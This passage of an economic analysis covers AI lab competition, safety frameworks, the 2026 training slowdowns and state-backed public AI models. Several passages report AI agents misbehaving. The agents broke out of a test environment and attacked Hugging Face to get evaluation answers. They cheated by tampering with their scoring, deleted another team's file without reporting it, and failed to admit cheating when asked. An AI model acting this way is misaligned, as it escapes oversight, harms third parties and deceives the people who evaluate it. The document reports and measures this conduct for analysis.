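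On paper, this sets the profit weight θ to zero for safety decisions and leaves it positive for everything else. An agreement with two attorneys general is harder to escape than a charter. But the 2019 caps lasted about six years, so a rival has reason to doubt that the present structure is permanent.

### The race to the top and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the company's strategy a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can make the whole industry safer by publishing safety techniques that others adopt, attracting good researchers with responsible practices that others then have to match, and giving the public the information it needs to oversee AI. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that those companies almost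 always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it.

This resembles the quality models in which a private firm improves its product to keep its customers, except that here the firm wants to keep its recruits. The size of the effect depends on what the practice costs. Suppose a rival lacks a safeguard and so loses ten of its preferred candidates a year, each worth $3 million more to it than the person it hires instead. That is a loss of $30 million a year, so the rival will copy the safeguard if it costs $20 million a year. It won't copy a delay that costs $500 million, because it would need to gain about 167 such candidates to recover that. Competition for staff should therefore spread cheap practices much more readily than slowdowns.

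Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, bases the critics' case on this admission. It argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead on safety, and so leads others to race on both. If even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, this is a bad trade, especially since Amodei says the strategy also works to some extent from second place.

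A more direct defense is that a careful lab might win. Amodei says the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, although in the same essay he rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. In a comment under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley illustrates the argument with hypothetical numbers. A lab that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does, would be making a bad bet by stopping alone.

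The calculation changes if the lab might not win and its presence makes others hurry. With a one-in-three chance of winning, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. If the extra competition lowers every lab's chance of producing a good outcome by more than about seven percentage points, the lab does more harm than good. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and its critics is about how large that reduction is.

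### Which practices rivals copied

Anthropic's early restraint had no visible influence on the race. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic had made no public commitment for rivals to respond to, and it described its decision only after the race for customers had begun.

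Safety frameworks are a better test because developers publish them. A framework describes which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and which safeguards it will require if it finds those abilities.

| Developer | First framework | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | February 2026: dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if safeguards were inadequate |
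| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025: allowed itself to relax requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | September 2025: added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers |

OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind within eight, which fits the race to the top, but governments were also pressing labs to publish. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the third summit, in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, and Musk's company xAI published a draft. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to have a framework, so having one is no longer much evidence of a lab's motives.

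The later changes show that imitation can also lower standards. OpenAI's 2025 clause makes its safeguards depend partly on those of its least careful serious rival, although OpenAI promised to say publicly if it relaxed them and to keep them stricter than the rival's. Anthropic also cited competitors in 2026, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody if they went ahead. If safeguards are strategic complements, a lab that weakens its safeguards encourages other labs to weaken theirs.

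Labs can't simply agree to keep their standards up or slow down together, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter labs from cooperating on safety, and proposes legal protection for such cooperation. Leading by example doesn't require an agreement, which is part of its appeal to a company that wants its rivals to change.

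### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. On August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, attributed these decisions to the attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

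Anthropic followed on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), which called for slower progress across the industry, citing the speed at which AI was helping to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that "we will do the same" (reproduced in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

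This is the clearest dated case of a rival copying a safety practice from Anthropic. But the practice was a promise, a much smaller sacrifice than a delay, and OpenAI had been discussing a slower pace for weeks. A White House accord later that month also encouraged similar steps across the industry. The slowdown itself started at OpenAI after an accident there, and Anthropic called for one only afterward. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two profit-seeking firms may both slow down once the danger is high enough, fits these events at least as well as the race to the top does.

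Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that when Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, it was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applies to every lab preserves the leader's position, so the call was weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. A delay that applies only to Anthropic is stronger evidence, because it gives rivals time to catch up.

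Amodei announced such a delay on November 30. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and would wait longer if necessary. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work, and *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026) reports that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

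As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. The delay is meant to prevent the fastest form of recursive self-improvement, in which each new model is immediately used to develop the next. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

OpenAI replied hours later with *People must remain in control of the future*, which instead proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved. According to Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, OpenAI also wrote about sharing each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. That could help rivals judge how far ahead a lab's unreleased models are. OpenAI added that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most powerful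 models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, mentions no rival that matched Anthropic's new delay or its 14-day wait, though competitors had less than a day to respond.

### How much time the delay buys

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But a delay that badly hurts one lab's position in the race may slow the arrival of dangerous AI very little.

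Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait. If labs kept to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

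In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive, and 37 days is about a tenth of one year. The two sets of estimates agree closely, but both rest on the same model, so they aren't independent.

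Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China.

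These estimates measure only time. If six weeks of security work prevented the theft of a powerful model, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days. It could also make other labs more willing to slow down, as in the race models where speeds are strategic complements, but only those labs' later behavior would show this.

### What outsiders can check

Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether anybody outside Anthropic could tell if a delay was real, since the company might have finished pretraining one group of models and be moving on to the later stages of training anyway. A reply argued that an employee would expose a fake delay. Rivals who can't check a promise themselves have to rely on employees to do this, or on outside evaluators with enough access to know.

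The evaluators that Amodei proposed in September are meant to fill this gap. They would check that a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the lab's finished models and how it trains them. Amodei gives the example of METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems. He compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

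A lab may have good reasons to limit what evaluators see, since some information would help someone steal or misuse a model. But if employees are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, the evaluator learns less, and rivals have less reason to believe that the lab is keeping its promises.

### Whether a mission predicts conduct

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how AI models behave in safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

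| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Of the 20 models, the seven that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. We would expect this if a safety mission affected conduct. Between these two labs, the one with the stronger reputation for caution did slightly worse. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

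The gap between Google DeepMind's two models is much larger than the gap between its better model and those of either mission-driven lab. Both Google models come from the same company with the same stated goals, so something other than those goals must explain most of the difference, such as the models' size, age or training. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. OpenAI and Anthropic may do well partly because they have more money and experience than most of the others.

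Cheating is also a poor test of a mission because it hurts the customer, so a profit maximizer has good reason to prevent it too. Protection against misuse is a better test because it mostly benefits people other than the customer. When Gray Swan tested whether models would help with chemical weapons, a single attempt got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. This difference is also in the direction we would expect from a safety mission, though any developer might fear the lawsuits and new laws that would follow a chemical attack.

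Good test scores don't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on an evaluation, and they came from the developer whose newest model now cheats least. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. The British government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

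### The race without these labs

Amodei's central claim is that the overall risk from AI is lower because Anthropic exists. Nobody can observe how the race would have gone without the company. Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or more capable. Its investors might have backed a developer with no safety mission, in which case Anthropic replaced a more dangerous rival instead of adding to the competition. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI, whose founders wanted a counterweight to Google.

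The available evidence is probably skewed toward the labs' account, because the benefits they claim are easier to document than the harm their critics fear. A rival that publishes a safety framework or admits outside evaluators leaves a dated announcement, but if it releases a model two months early because Claude has improved, it has no reason to say so. Internal records of how developers chose their release dates would help measure this effect on timing, as would a comparison of how quickly each lab released its next model after a competitor took the lead.

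## State-backed and public-option AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies with a public purpose, but governments also fund AI models. Some people want governments to provide a "public option" that anyone can use alongside private models. Such a project could compete at the frontier, serve as a cheap fallback that limits what private labs can charge, or act as a research facility that trains specialists and shares its methods. Existing projects mostly do research, and many of the cheap fallbacks businesses use come from Chinese companies.

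### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop the Apertus language models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The research program behind Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026), started in December 2023 with 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour on one of the chips that train AI models. The program's supercomputer, Alps, has just over 10,000 of these chips, so 10 million GPU hours is about six weeks of the whole machine's time. Renting that much time at an assumed 5 dollars per GPU hour would cost about 50 million dollars, whereas the leading private labs spend billions.

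The Apertus team publishes its models' weights, training data and code, and the license allows commercial use. The project's stated aim is to give organizations a transparent model to build on. When CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 in July, project co-leader Imanol Schlag said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

The Swiss AI model Apertus had four million downloads by September 2026, at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 adapted versions, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Downloads had passed six million by late October, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*. By comparison, one of Meta's smaller Llama models had about six million downloads a month in January 2026, according to *If open source is to win, it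 must go public*, a position paper by Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025, later updated).

The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. The Swiss technology company Proton offers Apertus in its assistant, Lumo, which gives the researchers their first direct feedback from everyday use (Anchisi 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). In Lumo, the public model is an input to a private product rather than a competitor.

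Apertus is well behind the frontier. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses it for translation, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. In the team's own tests, the largest model scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Part of the gap exists because the team trains only on data it can disclose.

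SATW's *Compliant by design* argues against judging Apertus by comparison with ChatGPT, because the project also lets students work on a modern AI model, which few get to do. By that standard, Apertus is a success as a research facility, regardless of how it ranks among chatbots.

### Projects elsewhere

| Project | Who runs it | What it offers | Closest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | Two federal universities and CSCS | Fully open models | Research facility, fallback for some uses |
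| OpenEuroLLM, Europe | 20 European institutions | Fully open models | Research facility |
| SEA-LION, Singapore | AI Singapore, a government program | Open models for Southeast Asian languages | Research facility, fallback for some languages |
| Falcon, Abu Dhabi | A government research institute | Open-weight models | Research facility, fallback for some uses |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | A company set up by the sovereign wealth fund | AI services and computing for sale | State-owned commercial firm |
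| IndiaAI Mission, India | The national government | Subsidized computing | Funder of companies and researchers |
| National AI Research Resource, United States | The National Science Foundation and partners | Computing for researchers | Research facility |

OpenEuroLLM has more than 10 million GPU hours on four public supercomputers, about as much as the Swiss program started with. Tan and colleagues, who advocate public AI, say the quality of its models has so far been unremarkable. They explain that earlier European projects split public computing among models for individual languages, so none had enough to reach the frontier.

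India approved its AI mission in 2024 with a budget of about 1.25 billion dollars over five years. Some of this money subsidizes computing for private companies such as Sarvam, which builds models for Indian languages. In a mixed oligopoly model, that spending is closer to a subsidy for private firms than to a public firm. Saudi Arabia's Humain is state-owned, but ownership alone doesn't make it a public firm in the model's sense. The Financial Times' *Should the public sector build its own AI?* contrasts Humain with Apertus, which the public sector controls and anyone can use for free.

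None of these projects is a serious rival to the leading private labs at the frontier. A proposal published by Public AI, a network that campaigns for such projects, attributes the weakness of national efforts to too little money, lower pay than private labs offer, regulation and fragmented markets. It suggests that middle powers such as Canada, Germany and Japan combine their efforts in an "Airbus for AI", named after the European aircraft maker. A pooled project might reach the frontier, but it would then add another competitor to the race.

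### Cheap models and the price of expensive ones

A public model limits what a private lab can charge only if it is the buyer's best alternative. Suppose a company gets 100 dollars of value from a leading private model and 40 from a free public one that costs 10 to run. The public model leaves the company 30 dollars better off, so the private lab can charge up to 70. If another free model gives 70 dollars of value for the same running cost, the private lab can charge only 40, and the public model no longer affects the price. The public model still matters to buyers who want something the other free model lacks. AI Singapore, for example, adapted Apertus partly because researchers can see exactly what data went into it.

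For many American companies, the better free AI model is Chinese. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation, led by their Republican chairmen, into American companies' use of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarizes what three companies told the committees. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, because anyone can download the weights, so spending figures are a poor measure of how many companies have switched.

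The third company, Anysphere, built its Composer 2 coding model on a model from Moonshot, a Beijing startup. Anysphere's Cursor platform competes with American labs' coding tools, so a cheap foreign model can also help a domestic company compete with those labs. Fortune (2026) mentions reports that another American startup, Lindy, entirely replaced Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's.

In November 2025, The Wire China (2025) cited an estimate that Chinese models typically cost users about a fifth as much as foreign ones. The quality gap has since narrowed, and by July 2026 Fortune called Chinese models competitive on capability.

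This is good evidence that buyers switch, but it doesn't show that American labs cut their prices in response. AI prices also fall because computing and training methods improve. And if the customers who leave are the most price-sensitive, a lab may charge the rest more, as private pharmacies did in Chile. A better test would track American prices before and after a major Chinese release, comparing tasks the new models do well with tasks they do badly.

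Most of the Chinese developers are private firms, so their low prices aren't evidence about public ownership. But according to the House Homeland Security Committee, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses. The committee also cites federal findings that major developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities. If the findings are correct, some of the price advantage comes from research that American labs paid for.

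The chairmen warn that the low prices are meant to create dependence, and note that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The strategy they describe resembles that of the sellers in laboratory markets who drove out a competitor and then charged a monopoly price. But a company can keep using weights it has already downloaded. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace its most deeply embedded Chinese model, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. This suggests that a developer who raised prices would lose many customers, at least while other good open models exist.

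Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build an American open-weight alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with a similar aim. If the ban came first, affected buyers would lose their cheapest option before they had a replacement.

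Lower prices are only part of the effect on welfare. In September 2026 an American lab reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing can remove its safeguards. In the standard models, a low-priced rival raises welfare by expanding output, but here that expansion gives more people access to a dangerous capability.

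### The case for a public option and the objections to it

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) describes a public option in which public institutions would build and run AI models under democratic control, and private companies would have to match or beat those models to win business. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) proposes a larger program in which the government would also own cloud infrastructure and regulate private AI companies like utilities. It argues that this would serve American security better than leaving a few leading companies unrestrained.

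Tan and colleagues answer the objection that good free models already exist. The owners of those models can withdraw them, as Alibaba did with the free version of its Qwen coding tool in April 2026. Weights are also useless to most people unless somebody pays for the servers that run them. A nonprofit service from Public AI, described in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), therefore offers free access to Apertus on computing that donors provide. Tan works for the network behind this service, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The argument is that a public option can be worth having as a fallback even if it doesn't lower today's prices.

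The objections are strongest against a public lab at the frontier. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI* predicts that the government would have to bid against the richest companies in history for engineers and chips, and that its model would be obsolete before it was finished. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, adds that government plans tend to rest on ideas about AI that are already six months out of date. Tan and colleagues reply that public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, but none of those projects had to catch up with private companies that already led the field. The Human Genome Project, which kept pace with a private rival, is a more useful precedent.

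A frontier lab can't survive being two years behind, but a translation service can, and the lag hardly matters for teaching students how to train a model. Advocates who want price competition need a model close to the best free alternative and continued funding for new versions. A much less capable model is enough if the goal is insurance or research.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute expects politicians who control public AI projects to choose data center sites that please voters and powerful colleagues. The institutions that run a project may also favor themselves. The Swiss Science Council (2026) reports a perception that the Swiss AI Initiative benefits the federal universities and their institutes more than the country. A government could also influence how its model answers political questions, though publishing the training data and code, as the Apertus team does, makes this easier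 to detect.

The last objection is that a public lab might add to the race. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as pursuing something like a safety-first public project, which could make private labs more careful. The Swiss model, Apertus, is too far behind to have this effect because private labs don't have to worry about losing the race to it. For the same reason, it is unlikely to speed up the race.

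A public lab strong enough to matter could do either. As in the earlier race example, the outcome depends on whether it replaces a competitor or joins the race. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose something closer to replacement. Taking scarce engineers and chips from private labs would have an effect similar to replacing a competitor, so the complaint that a public lab would do this is partly a point in its favor if the lab is cautious.

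### When the free service is crowded

A free public option will often have more applicants than places. In *Luck Out or Outpay?*, Mekonnen (2026) studies how a private seller responds when buyers can either pay it for guaranteed access or enter a lottery for a free place. As more people enter the lottery, the odds get worse and buyers will pay more to avoid it. The seller therefore has a reason to serve fewer people and leave the rest to crowd the public option.

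In Mekonnen's opening example, scaled here to 100 buyers, 25 value the good at 1 dollar, 50 at 4 dollars and 25 at 11 dollars. The good costs nothing to produce. A monopolist charges 4 dollars and sells to the 75 buyers who value it at 4 dollars or more. The government then opens a free service with 25 places, meant for the 25 people who were priced out. But the middle group also wants the free places, because 4 dollars is all the good is worth to them and they gain nothing by buying it.

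The monopolist could cut its price to 2 dollars and keep half of the middle group, for a profit of 100. It earns more by giving up the whole group, which leaves 75 people competing for 25 places in the lottery, each with a one-in-three chance. A buyer with a value of 11 expects to gain 3.67 from the lottery, so the monopolist can charge 7.33 and earn 183. The price nearly doubles, and buyers' total surplus drops from 175 to 167.

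The monopolist would still rather have no public service, since it earned 300 before. It gains from crowding only once the service exists. More public capacity always lowers its profit and improves the odds for those who rely on the free service, although some shortage remains. More capacity also lowers the private price when buyers' values are spread evenly, but may not under other distributions. The next table shows an even spread, with 100 buyers whose values range from 0 to 100 dollars and a free service with 20 places.

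| Private sellers | Price without the free service | Price with it | Buyers who pay | Chance of a free place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 33 | 27 | 53 | 43% |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 64 | 56% |
| 9 | 10 | 8 | 72 | 71% |

People who value the service above a cutoff pay for it, and everyone else enters the lottery. With one seller, the cutoff is 60 dollars. Turning customers away crowds the lottery, which raises the price sellers can charge. When there are more sellers, each gets only a share of that gain and has more to lose by turning customers away, so the price falls and fewer people enter the lottery. Adding a second seller lowers the price more than the free service does. Even a single seller helps those who don't buy from it, because without any private seller all 100 people would compete for the 20 free places.

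Mixed oligopoly models seem to apply naturally to public computing. The Swiss AI Initiative allocated 8.5 million GPU hours in its third competition for large projects, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* (2026). A research group that can't wait for the next competition can rent from a commercial cloud. If only a few companies offered suitable computing, they would gain from longer waits for public computing.

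But the effect is probably weak. Reviewers choose the projects, so the groups with the most valuable research may get free computing instead of renting it. Groups that are turned down can still rent afterward, and Mekonnen finds that the incentive to crowd the public service disappears when buyers can try it first. Cloud companies also sell mainly to businesses, so they are unlikely to set prices with the academic queue in mind. The model fits better when users must commit to one option, as a startup must if waiting for a decision would make it miss its market.

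Prices depend more on who can apply for public computing. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends giving public-interest projects priority under published rules. That directs scarce computing to people who would otherwise go without, but it gives businesses no alternative to private suppliers, so it does little to limit the prices businesses pay. Public capacity also adds to total capacity in Mekonnen's model, but when chips are scarce, a government that buys more of them may leave private suppliers with fewer, and the total may hardly change.

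### Whose welfare a state project counts

Governments usually build AI models for their own citizens. Antoine Bosselut, a co-founder of Apertus, told Swiss broadcaster RTS that foreign developers could cut off Switzerland's access overnight. A government with this fear would prefer a domestic lab to win the AI race even if a foreign lab were just as careful. In output markets, a public firm competes harder when it ignores foreign profits, and a state-backed lab may also compete harder in an AI race for this reason.

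In the race example with two labs, extra speed makes a lab more likely to win but more dangerous if it wins. Suppose one lab belongs to a state that values a safe win by its own lab at 1, a safe win by the foreign lab at w, and a catastrophe at 0. The foreign lab maximizes profit.

| Value of a safe foreign win (w) | State lab's speed | Foreign lab's speed | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
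| 1 | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.304 | 0.274 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

When w is 1, the state doesn't mind who wins, and its lab behaves like the safety lab in the earlier example. When w is 0, the lab behaves exactly like a profit maximizer, even though it earns nothing for shareholders. Counting a foreign success at half value eliminates about three-fifths of the reduction in risk. If both labs belong to such states, the risk is 0.200, whereas two states that didn't mind who won could both go as slowly as they liked.

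The national security case for public AI therefore conflicts with the safety case. The more a government fears a foreign victory, the lower its w and the less careful its lab will be. An international project would count the welfare of all its members' citizens, so the members would have no reason to race each other. But the middle powers' proposed Airbus for AI would leave out the United States and China, home to its strongest competitors.
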